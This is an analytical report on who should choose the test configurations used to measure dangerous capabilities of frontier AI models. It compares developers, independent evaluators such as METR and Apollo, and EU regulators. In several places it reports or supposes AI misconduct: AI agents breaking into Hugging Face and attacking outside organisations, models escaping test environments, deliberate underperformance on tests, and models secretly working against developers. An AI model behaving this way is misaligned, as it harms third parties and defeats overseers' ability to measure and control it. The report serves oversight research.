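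Anthropic's CEO and its Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member, decide whether a Risk Report is adequate. Outside review is required only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors, asks for it, or if the report covers a model that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research and the public version omits important information. The policy is voluntary, and Anthropic handles its legal duties in a separate compliance framework, so it may have a commitment on elicitation elsewhere even though the clause is missing from this policy.

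According to the Frontier Model Forum, the developer also specifies the dangerous capabilities in advance under Google's Frontier Safety Framework, and its assessments inform the decisions that follow.

At OpenAI and Anthropic, senior staff approve a conclusion about risk, but neither company's framework requires anyone to separately approve the list of configurations. The Frontier Model Forum mentions that some developers appoint reviewers to challenge an assessment's methods. This comes closer to a check on the configurations, but those reviewers also work inside the company.

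### What companies have reported

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared what eight companies had published about elicitation with the standard in the EU's Code of Practice. Three of them had reported their methods in some detail. The table sorts their methods by the five dimensions of a configuration. "Weapons" means tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

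| Dimension | Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | OpenAI (GPT-5) | Google DeepMind (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Weapons | Used, tests not specified | Weapons, cyber |
| Scaffold | Weapons, cyber | Used, tests not specified | Cyber, AI research, deception |
| Tools | Weapons, cyber | Cyber | Cyber |
| Inference budget | Weapons, cyber, alignment | Cyber, AI self-improvement | Cyber, AI research, deception |
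| Fine-tuning | Weapons (version without refusals) | Used, tests not specified | None listed |

The entry for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba was "Not Mentioned". Those companies may have done elicitation without publishing it, but readers could not tell.

OpenAI has since become more specific about its test set-ups. Its GPT-5 system card said it had used special training, scaffolds and prompts where relevant, without saying in which tests. The GPT-5.5 card names the prompt version and the tools used in particular cyber tests. OpenAI also now gives the model 16 attempts at each capture-the-flag exercise, up from 12. In its playbook, OpenAI asks evaluators to report the scaffold, the budget and why the set-up is a credible proxy for the capability being tested.

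Anthropic's Risk Reports, which began in 2026 after the comparison, must describe the evidence for each model they cover, but the policy doesn't require Anthropic to list the configurations it tried. A company could report all five dimensions in full and still leave out its strongest configuration, so more disclosure would solve only part of the problem.

### Who interprets "credible" and "reasonable"

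OpenAI's standard for a ceiling claim is the strongest "credible" set-up, with the resources a capable user would "reasonably use". The Frontier Model Forum similarly asks what relevant attackers could "realistically achieve". Tests need some limit like this because they can't include everything a government with unlimited money might try. But when developers run the tests, they also decide what counts as credible, reasonable or realistic.

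Published guidance leaves room for disagreement about fine-tuning. OpenAI's framework gives it as an example of what testers should do if the company will release the model's weights. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that test versions might include extra fine-tuning on the dangerous skill, and doesn't limit this to models whose weights will be released. A company that trusts its security could reasonably leave that training out, while a critic who worries about stolen weights could reasonably insist on it. Leaving out one of the two fine-tuning states in the earlier example removes 144 of the 288 configurations.

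For the inference budget, OpenAI suggests a way to make the disagreement smaller. Where an attacker can try repeatedly, testers should consider the expected cost of one success as well as the success rate. If each attempt costs c dollars and succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, that cost is

c / p.

Even at a success rate of 2%, a success costs only $500 on average if each attempt costs $10. A reader can then ask whether the relevant attacker has $500, which is easier to settle than whether 50 attempts are "reasonable". The calculation works only if the attacker can recognise a success and can fail many times without getting caught. It also takes the scaffold and prompt as given, so it can't show whether a better scaffold would have raised the success rate.

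### Opposed incentives

A developer benefits from high scores when it launches a product, because customers compare models. In a dangerous-capability test, a low score can spare it from having to add safeguards. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" level needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. A developer could therefore want strong configurations for the launch and weak ones for the dangerous-capability test.

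The closest documented case of a mismatch between product and test is in the opposite direction. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on its own tests of an upcoming model, Astra, it could not rule out the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework then required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until the safeguards were ready.

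OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) confirmed the rating. One test used 20 recent, serious flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra turned flaws into working attacks far more often than an earlier model and found two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI notes that these results came from Daybreak Blue, its access programme for defensive security work, and "not the default production configuration", which is more restricted. In separate jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, so testing only the default version could have made it look much less capable.

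OpenAI used the stronger configuration in the dangerous-capability test, published the result and accepted a delay. Developers can fairly point to this as evidence that they don't always follow the incentive to score low. They can also cite cases where OpenAI treated a model as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule out that the model had.

But cybersecurity is a favourable case for developers, because they can also sell skill at finding flaws. OpenAI planned to offer Astra's advanced cyber abilities to defenders through Daybreak Blue, so a high score had commercial benefits as well as drawbacks. A high score on a test of weapons-making has little commercial value. If a developer reported one even though it delayed a release, that would be stronger evidence that developers can resist the incentive.

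Developers also reply that different people build the model and run these tests. The Frontier Model Forum says most frontier developers separate the two teams, and some also separate the testers from those who make the final decision. This protects testers from some of the pressure to release, but the company can reorganise its teams at any time. In August 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team the month before. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

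In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its dangerous-capability tests had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N (generating several answers and keeping the best) and chain-of-thought prompting (asking the model to reason step by step). It judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low and said it had begun to track such gaps. The disclosure doesn't name the tests or the model, so readers can't compare those configurations with the ones behind the company's product scores.

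Time pressure is at least as plausible an explanation as intent, which nothing in that disclosure suggests. In the same review, Anthropic extended the interval between tests from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed elicitation.

A developer could therefore under-elicit a model on purpose, but neither the Astra case nor Anthropic's disclosure shows this happening. Outsiders would struggle to detect it, because a weak configuration gives the same low score whether the company chose it deliberately or by mistake. Readers know about Anthropic's missing techniques only because Anthropic reported them.

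Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* warns that one company's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. It concludes that it would probably be best for third parties, rather than developers, to have the final say on which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems and whether that case is good enough.

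## The case for letting independent evaluators define the set

Independent evaluators such as METR and AISI have less reason than the company that built the model to leave out a strong configuration, because they have no model to release and so less to lose from a high score.

Independent evaluators also have interests that could bias them. They need developers to invite them back, which could make them lenient, and an organisation whose donors worry about AI risk may gain from alarming results. When a test is meant to establish the most a model can do, a bias towards finding danger does less damage than a bias against finding it, because it pushes the tester towards stronger configurations. If the scoring is sound, the tester's bias can't make a model pass a task that is beyond it.

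Evaluators also see models from several developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an exercise in which each participating company let METR test its most capable internal models and read their raw reasoning. An evaluator with this access could notice when one company's tests omit a technique that works well on another company's model.

Developers have reason to worry about the same flow of knowledge. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that evaluators who work with several companies could unintentionally carry trade secrets from one company to another. The risk is hard to separate from the benefit, because a good elicitation technique may itself be a trade secret.

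Charnock and colleagues also argue that outside reviewers bring different skills and methods, which can expose a company's blind spots. OpenAI seems to accept at least part of this argument. Its *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes open-ended work in which outside teams "apply their own methods". For GPT-5, this work included testing on offensive cybersecurity and planning laboratory work.

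Adding an independent evaluator's configurations can't lower the highest score, for the same reason that OpenAI's Codex floor can't. But evaluators who define the whole set also need a sound way to decide which configurations to leave out and when to stop looking for more.

### How METR and AISI choose configurations

METR proposed in its 2024 elicitation guidelines that the evaluator split the tasks into a development set for improving the set-up and a test set for producing the score. This makes it harder to tailor a scaffold to the test tasks.

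The evaluator starts by fine-tuning the model to follow instructions and use tools, and gives it the best scaffold available. The model must at least be able to reason step by step, use a command line and manage tasks too long for it to process at once. If there are several scaffolds or fine-tuned versions, the evaluator uses the one that performs best. An evaluator who can't run them all has to justify the selection.

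Next, the evaluator reads the failed runs on the development set and sorts the failures by how easily more elicitation could fix them.

| Type of failure | Example | Treatment on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious (an easy fix would work on almost any task) | The model refuses, or a bug cuts off its instructions | Fix it and rerun, patch it and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real (no obvious fix) | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Try to fix it on the development set, then let remaining failures stand |
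| Tradeoff (a fix for this task could hurt on others) | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or as real after trying to fix it on the development set |

The evaluator stops tuning after dealing with every spurious failure and all the other major types of failure. If new types keep appearing, dealing with the five most important causes is enough.

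Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 test runs, and of the 40 failures, 15 are spurious, 10 are tradeoffs and 15 are real. Counting the spurious failures as successes raises the score to 75, and counting the tradeoffs as well raises it to 85. METR's guidelines allow either treatment of tradeoffs, so two careful evaluators could score the same runs 10 points apart.

METR does limit this discretion in one direction by saying that evaluators should not exclude or repeat runs in a way that lowers the total score. They should also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and ideally another team then tries to beat it. METR also suggests trying the procedure on a "password-locked" model, which shows a certain skill only when the prompt contains a password. Evaluators can then check whether their elicitation recovers an ability they know the model has.

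METR had not yet run a full evaluation with this method, and called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". The method also searches for one strong configuration, so it gives the top of a specification curve but not the results from other configurations. It also relies partly on developers, whom METR expected to have much better scaffolds than the baseline ones it offered.

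AISI's protocol is closer to a laboratory checklist. Researchers establish a baseline, choose a type of analysis and run a small pilot. They guard against data leakage, in which information about the test tasks gets into the material used for tuning. They fix obvious failures, check that the model uses its tools properly and work through prompting techniques that might help.

AISI's researchers report failed techniques as well as successful ones, mainly so that colleagues don't repeat the failures. If evaluators published such records, readers could see which configurations a team had tried and dropped. AISI treats the more intuitive parts of elicitation as evolving norms, so its checklist still leaves much to the judgement of whoever runs the test.

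### GPT-5 and XBOW

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that the model had modest hacking ability. GPT-5 did about as well on capture-the-flag exercises as o3, an earlier OpenAI model, and couldn't complete any of the simulated network attacks unaided. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5 fell short of its "High" threshold for cyber risk, with its usual caveat that the results were probably lower bounds on the model's ability.

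The security company XBOW soon published a much more striking result. XBOW sells a platform of AI agents for penetration testing, which means attacking a client's systems with permission to find their weaknesses. *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (De Moor and Ziegler, 2025) explains that a central coordinator directs agents that specialise in different kinds of flaw. The agents use tools that XBOW designed for language models, because the models struggle with the software human testers use.

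XBOW had been running its agent on a mixture of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. It swapped in GPT-5 and compared the results.

| Measure | Sonnet and Gemini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on XBOW's internal benchmark | 55% | 79% |
| Share of the other set-up's findings identified in a single run | 23% | 70% |
| Median number of steps to produce an exploit | 24 | 17 |
| False positives in tests for file-reading flaws | 18% | 0% |

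With GPT-5, the agent also broke into nearly twice as many live targets in the same time. XBOW says performance more than doubled, but the gain depends on the measure, and the benchmark pass rate rose by less than half. The company had a commercial reason to publicise the result, since it credits much of the improvement to the platform it sells.

OpenAI compared GPT-5 with o3 on its own exercises, while XBOW compared GPT-5 with Sonnet and Gemini on an internal benchmark and live systems. De Moor and Ziegler mention that they got little benefit from o3, but give no figures. XBOW changed the model while keeping the same scaffold, so its results don't measure how much the scaffold added. Measuring that would require running GPT-5 on the same tasks with both OpenAI's scaffold and XBOW's.

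In a scaffold built by specialists, GPT-5 clearly outperformed the best models XBOW had used before. That makes it hard to believe that GPT-5 was no advance at hacking, which anyone who had read only OpenAI's results could reasonably have concluded. The case doesn't show that XBOW doubled GPT-5's own score or that the model had reached OpenAI's "High" threshold, and De Moor and Ziegler say they don't dispute OpenAI's assessment.

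Unlike most outside evaluators, XBOW earns money when a model finds more flaws. That makes it a poor judge of its own success, but gives it more reason to build a strong scaffold. Its results came out after GPT-5's release, too late to affect OpenAI's decision. To include such a scaffold in the set, an evaluator would have to bring in a company like XBOW before release.

### Short access and uneven effort

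Few evaluators have time to build anything like XBOW's platform for a single test. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators usually get days rather than weeks with a model, and Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon study, which is more work than one engineer could do in a week, even without running any tests.

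METR put less effort into the other models in that study, which can also distort comparisons. If tuning adds 10 points and an evaluator tunes only one of two equally capable models, that model will look 10 points better. METR treats its estimates as lower bounds, but some may be much further below the model's real ability than others.

The developer's terms of access also determine which configurations an evaluator can choose from. Charnock and colleagues distinguish black-box access, which only lets evaluators send queries and read the outputs, from white-box access, which also gives them the model's internals and lets them fine-tune it. With black-box access, an evaluator can vary the prompt, scaffold, tools and budget (up to the developer's limit), but can't fine-tune the model.

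Outside evaluators have faced this problem since they first tested frontier models. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which tested GPT-4 before its release. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes ARC's view at the time that it could not reliably judge the risks of the launch version without testing the final model and doing its own fine-tuning.

Academic research shows that independence does not guarantee up-to-date tests either. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited papers that test language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. They rated the models on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. An early version of the audit covered 4,766 papers, and the September 2026 version covers 18,574, of which 12,668 had the data needed for the main comparison.

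The median paper tested models 10.45 points below the best one available at the time, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. But most papers don't include test dates, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate them. Among 746 papers that did include a date, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Either the estimated dates exaggerate the gap, or researchers who report dates also tend to use newer models.

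Delays in publishing are a separate problem. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the average time between a model's release and the publication of a study testing it grew from about four months to a year and a half.

Gringras and Salahshoor's index rates models, so the gap of 10.45 points doesn't include losses from a weak scaffold or a small budget. Those would often be hard to estimate from the papers. Among full-text articles on reasoning models, only 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. The audit also illustrates how small losses could combine. If each of nine settings preserved 95% of a model's performance, and the losses were independent, the model would keep

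0.95⁹ ≈ 63%

of it. In practice the settings interact, so this is an illustration and not an estimate.

Most academic researchers test public models and aren't trying to find the most a model can do, so the audit can't show how well AISI or METR elicits dangerous capabilities. But it is a reason to check that independent evaluators have the necessary skill, time and access before giving them the decision.

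### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the heads of several AI companies called for embedded evaluators. These are outside staff who work within a company and have access to its internal systems. Soon afterwards, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026).

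The signatories want companies to use several independent evaluators, give them the same access as senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, and let them publish their methods and findings. They also want evaluators protected from retaliation, which is the condition most relevant to configurations. This protection would cover evaluators who choose "reasonable evaluation methods" that lead to unflattering results, and it would include continued funding.

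The signatories don't say who decides whether a method is reasonable, so a company could still object that a configuration is unrealistic. Some signatories lead or work for evaluation organisations, which would benefit from more access and secure funding.

Anthropic was the first to announce such an arrangement in detail. In October, it gave six METR staff computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between what evaluators understand about the company's systems and what the company itself understands. The METR staff still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

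Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. The terms Reuters describes cover access and publication, but not who chooses test configurations. With the same tools as Anthropic's risk teams, METR should be able to try much of what those teams can, though that also depends on how much computing power it gets.

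Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio is in the lowest of the company's three tiers, which covers narrow investigations that need Anthropic's approval before publication. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. This work is much closer to dangerous-capability testing than a general review of company practices is, but it has the tightest limits.

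In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations. OpenAI and the assessor agree on the scope at the start of each engagement. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms at length, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* summarises what each organisation will examine.

| Assessor | Agreed subject | Room to choose methods |
|---|---|---|
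| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities and elicitation experiments within that run |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Runs independent tests on selected models and checkpoints |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Runs independent tests on selected models |
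| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Uses its own platform to analyse them |

METR's agreement contains the clearest statement that an evaluator may choose how to elicit behaviour. But METR can make that choice only after both sides have agreed on the run, the access and the resources. OpenAI acknowledges that this scope is narrower than METR's proposal, which was for a broad survey of misalignment.

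All four assessments concern alignment and safeguards, so none directly tests whether a model can build a weapon or attack a network. They show how OpenAI negotiates with evaluators, but not whether it would give METR the same freedom in a dangerous-capability test, where a high score could delay a release.

Apollo announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would work at OpenAI for four months, under "scoped rules of access". According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo's access covers only the agreed claims, specific models and set periods. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but not simply because it is unfavourable. The agreement led to a public dispute within weeks.

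In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the audit's entire scope as one part of one model's training. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and that Apollo could ask for more. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), neither side has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't tell where the limit lies. The dispute does show that two sides can agree on a scope and still disagree widely about what the evaluator may examine.

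### Dependence on the developer

Critics of these arrangements object that an evaluator can't be independent if the developer controls its access. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who carries out the reviews, and experts told Reuters that this worries them. An evaluator that insists on an expensive or embarrassing configuration may not get another invitation. Developers can also favour evaluators whose methods they find comfortable, unless a public body such as the European Commission makes the appointments.

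A developer can control evaluators' access in detail. At OpenAI, Apollo's staff must involve the company in any substantive conversation with an employee it hasn't approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. An evaluator looking for missing configurations would want to hear informally from staff which scaffold worked best. OpenAI replies that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

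Money is the easier part of the problem to solve. Developers have given METR computing credits in the past, which gives them some control over an evaluator's inference budget. But in August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. That is over 280 times the $250,000 cost of running the 288 configurations in the earlier example. If none of the money comes from companies with a stake in the results, METR can pay for large inference budgets on any model it can access. It still can't buy access to an unreleased model or a version without refusals.

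Other evaluators are harder to classify. Goodfire's work at OpenAI is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Government bodies like AISI don't rely on developers for funding, but they face the same limit on access as METR.

Publication rights partly address evaluators' dependence on access. If an evaluator can say which models, tools or fine-tuned versions it lacked, readers can treat its highest score as a lower bound on the model's capability. Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. METR used a similar right in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

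METR could state its main conclusions freely, but it disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other AI developers. METR was studying how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, but a company could give the same reason for redacting an effective scaffold or fine-tuning method. An evaluator could then be free to choose which configurations count, while the developer removed some of them from the published results.

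Choosing the configurations also doesn't give evaluators power over what the company does with the results. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) examined 449 outside evaluation reports and identified 179 findings of significant risk. For 154 (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly linked to the finding. Companies may have fixed some of these problems without saying so. Governments made policy responses to 40 of a wider group of 211 adverse findings, and only one of those responses was binding.

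## The case for rules set by regulators and standards bodies

An independent evaluator can report that a model is dangerous, but a regulator with legal powers can also demand access to the model, fine its developer or keep it off the market. Elections also make a government accountable to people whom an attack would harm, most of whom have no contract with the developer and no influence over the evaluator. Rishi Sunak, who created AISI as British prime minister, said in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that "companies can't be left to mark their own homework."

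Accountability matters most when choosing which attacker to plan for. The choice between a lone amateur and a funded team that can fine-tune a stolen model largely determines which configurations count, and more testing can't settle it. A developer or nonprofit that makes this choice decides how much risk other people must live with, and those people can't remove it by voting.

Public rules can also bind every developer equally. If only one company tests its models with strong scaffolds and large budgets, it is the most likely to find a reason to delay a release, while less thorough competitors go ahead. A shared rule removes that disadvantage. It can also reach companies that don't disclose their elicitation practices voluntarily. When the Future of Life Institute compared eight companies in 2025, five had published nothing about elicitation.

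The law can require developers to give evaluators access that they now have to negotiate. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with Astra before its release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit that schedule, then got only four days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a nonprofit, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants laws that require outside evaluations and set how extensive they must be.

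### The EU Code's standard for elicitation

The European Union has gone furthest towards such laws. Its AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the market. A Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, describes one way to meet those duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must meet the duties another way. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* (2026).

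Appendix 3.1 of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires test results that are accurate within the test, hold outside it and can be reproduced. The glossary lists rerunning tests under different conditions and varying parts of the tests, such as the strength of the prompts, as one way to show accuracy. This resembles a specification curve, but the Code offers it only as an example.

Appendix 3.2, on elicitation, requires companies to use "at least state-of-the-art techniques" that minimise the risk of under-elicitation and of a model deliberately underperforming. It mentions test-time compute, rate limits, scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and prompt engineering, which touch on all five dimensions of a configuration. But these are also examples, and the Code does not specify a scaffold or set a minimum number of tokens or attempts.

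The glossary defines "best practice" as the methods that providers of these models accept as best, and "state of the art" as the forefront of research, which goes beyond best practice. A developer therefore can't defend a weak scaffold just by pointing out that its competitors use the same one. However, the developer initially judges where the forefront lies. It must keep a justification for that judgement in case the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, asks for it.

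One of the two minimum requirements in Appendix 3.2 is to match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors in the relevant risk scenario, which could mean anything from better prompts to extra fine-tuning. Because the company writes the scenario, it also decides which actors' abilities it has to match.

The Code describes an attacker much more precisely where it covers protecting models from theft. It assumes that outside groups trying to steal a model might have the equivalent of ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, several months, up to €1 million and existing attack infrastructure. At the roughly $10 per run that AISI paid on average, €1 million would buy about 100,000 attempts at a cyber task. The Code doesn't use this definition for elicitation, but if it did, a company would struggle to justify a small token limit in its capability tests.

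The second minimum requirement is that tests match the model's expected use. A company must test with scaffolds and tools equivalent to those in products it is planning or considering. It must also match those in existing products built on similar models, if it knows about the products and can't rule out that its own model will be used in a similar way. For example, XBOW's hacking platform ran on models from Anthropic and Google before it switched to GPT-5. If a developer knew about the platform and regarded those models as similar to its own, this clause would seem to require a scaffold of equivalent strength.

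Appendix 3.3 requires tests of safeguards, including against jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks. Appendix 3.4 then lists what testers need:

- access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, its reasoning traces and internal workings
- information such as the system prompt, relevant training data and past results
- enough time, with at least 20 business days given as appropriate for most risks and methods
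- enough computing power for long runs, parallel runs and reruns
- enough staff and engineering support, including to fix bugs and refusals that would lower the score

SecureBio had four days with Astra, a fifth of the 20 days the Code suggests. That doesn't necessarily breach the Code, because it gives 20 days as an example of adequate time, not as a minimum.

Appendix 3.5 requires qualified independent evaluators to test the model as well, with adequate access, time and other resources. It doesn't give them the right to approve the company's own list of configurations.

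Appendix 3 therefore sets a standard and leaves each company to draw up the list. Two companies could follow it in good faith and still test similar models differently, for example if only one has a scenario in which someone steals the model and fine-tunes it.

### Exceptions and reporting

During development, companies can run "lighter-touch" tests that don't have to follow Appendix 3. The results help determine whether to investigate further, so a weak configuration at this stage could delay the discovery of a dangerous capability. These tests can't replace the full assessment, which the company must complete before putting the model on the market.

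A company may skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model that qualifies as a safe reference. The new model must score no higher on short benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The company must also not foresee any materially different risk scenario or know of any difference that would materially increase the risk, and it must allow a safety margin for uncertainty.

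This exemption is somewhat circular, because benchmark scores depend on elicitation. In OpenAI's capture-the-flag tests, GPT-5 did about as well as o3, yet XBOW got little benefit from o3 and a lot from GPT-5. Nothing suggests that OpenAI used the exemption for GPT-5, and its other conditions might have ruled that out. But a company that relied mainly on scores from a weak scaffold could wrongly conclude that a new model needed no outside testing.

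The other exception applies when a company can't find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

Companies report their testing to the AI Office in a Model Report. According to the Code, the report must include:

- all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks
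- how the company elicited the model, and how scores compare across model versions and test settings
- at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- the access and resources that internal and external testers received
- any available reports from outside evaluators, or the reason there were none

The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. This is a major advantage over METR's position, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative from the published assessment. The public gets at most a summary of the report. The AI Office should normally get the report by the time the model goes on the market, though it can allow a delay of up to 15 business days if the company sends an interim version.

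Companies must also update the report if new tools or more inference compute materially change what the model can do, or if testing methods improve enough to undermine the earlier assessment. A much stronger scaffold that appeared after release could therefore require a company to reassess its model. But a company can't report results from a configuration that nobody has run, and the AI Office would have to notice that the configuration was missing.

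### The Commission's power to run its own tests

If the AI Office isn't satisfied with a company's tests, it can run its own. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can then run tests either to check whether the company is complying with the Act, when information requests haven't produced enough evidence, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a formal alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. Before asking for access, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal testing.

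The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, sets out how the Commission gets access to a model for testing. The Commission issues a decision that specifies the technical means of access, the conditions and the deadline. The access can be as broad as that of the company's own employees, and can include the source code, the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. The company must not impose technical or other constraints that materially impede the test.

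The regulation lists no configurations. However, the access it describes would let the Commission make its own choice on every dimension.

| Dimension | Relevant access | What the Commission could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A programming interface or internal access | Write its own prompts |
| Scaffold | A programming interface or internal access | Connect its own scaffold, or use one that employees use |
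| Tools | Access to inspect and change the system's state while it runs | Add tools or change the test environment |
| Inference budget | Minimum speed and throughput | Run long tasks and many attempts |
| Fine-tuning | Model weights | Remove refusals or train the model on a dangerous skill |

Throughput can determine how many configurations a tester can cover. Running the 288 configurations in the earlier example could require about 1.3 trillion tokens, which would take about five months at 100,000 tokens per second and about 15 days at a million per second. A company that grants full access could still make a broad test impossible by slowing the connection.

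The Commission can also require the company to disable logging of the Commission's use of the model. A company with such logs could learn which tasks and scaffolds the Commission uses and prepare its next model for them.

A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million, more than a thousand times the estimated cost of running all 288 configurations on one suite. In urgent cases, if there is initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage, the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings.

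These powers became enforceable on 2 August 2026, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported. Before then, the Commission depended on AI companies' voluntary cooperation. In May, OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but by then four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no access to its Mythos model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

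So far, the Commission appears to have used only its weaker power to demand information. The AI Office sent its first requests in late August, and some of the questions concerned independent external evaluations. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026) gives the date as the 24th, while *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq, 2026) gives it as the 29th. In October, the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents had attacked outside organisations. By early December there was no public sign of an Article 92 evaluation, so nobody yet knows which configurations the Commission would choose or whether a company would challenge its demands in court.

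It is also uncertain how far the EU AI Act applies to unreleased models. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the October investigation raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official has said that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing unless a model gets out and affects the EU market. On that reading, the Commission might be unable to test a dangerous model that a company uses only internally, even though METR and others have negotiated access to such models.

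For now, the AI Office is concentrating on who should do the testing. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* (2026) describes the Office's work on a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence. The Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invites experts to a workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluators. The workshop's questions include what access these evaluators need, what they may publish, and how to resolve disputes about the scope of an assessment, like the one between Apollo and OpenAI.

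### The United States and the United Kingdom

The United States has no comparable federal rule on elicitation. NIST's draft guidance on benchmark evaluations is voluntary. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* (2026) describes ten practices, also voluntary, that NIST and two security agencies issued in October. The practices cover agents that break out of their limits during training or testing, not how to find out what a model can do.

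In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a document that President Trump unveiled. NPR reported that the companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". A company could keep that promise by hiring an evaluator to review its safety practices, without letting the evaluator choose any test configurations.

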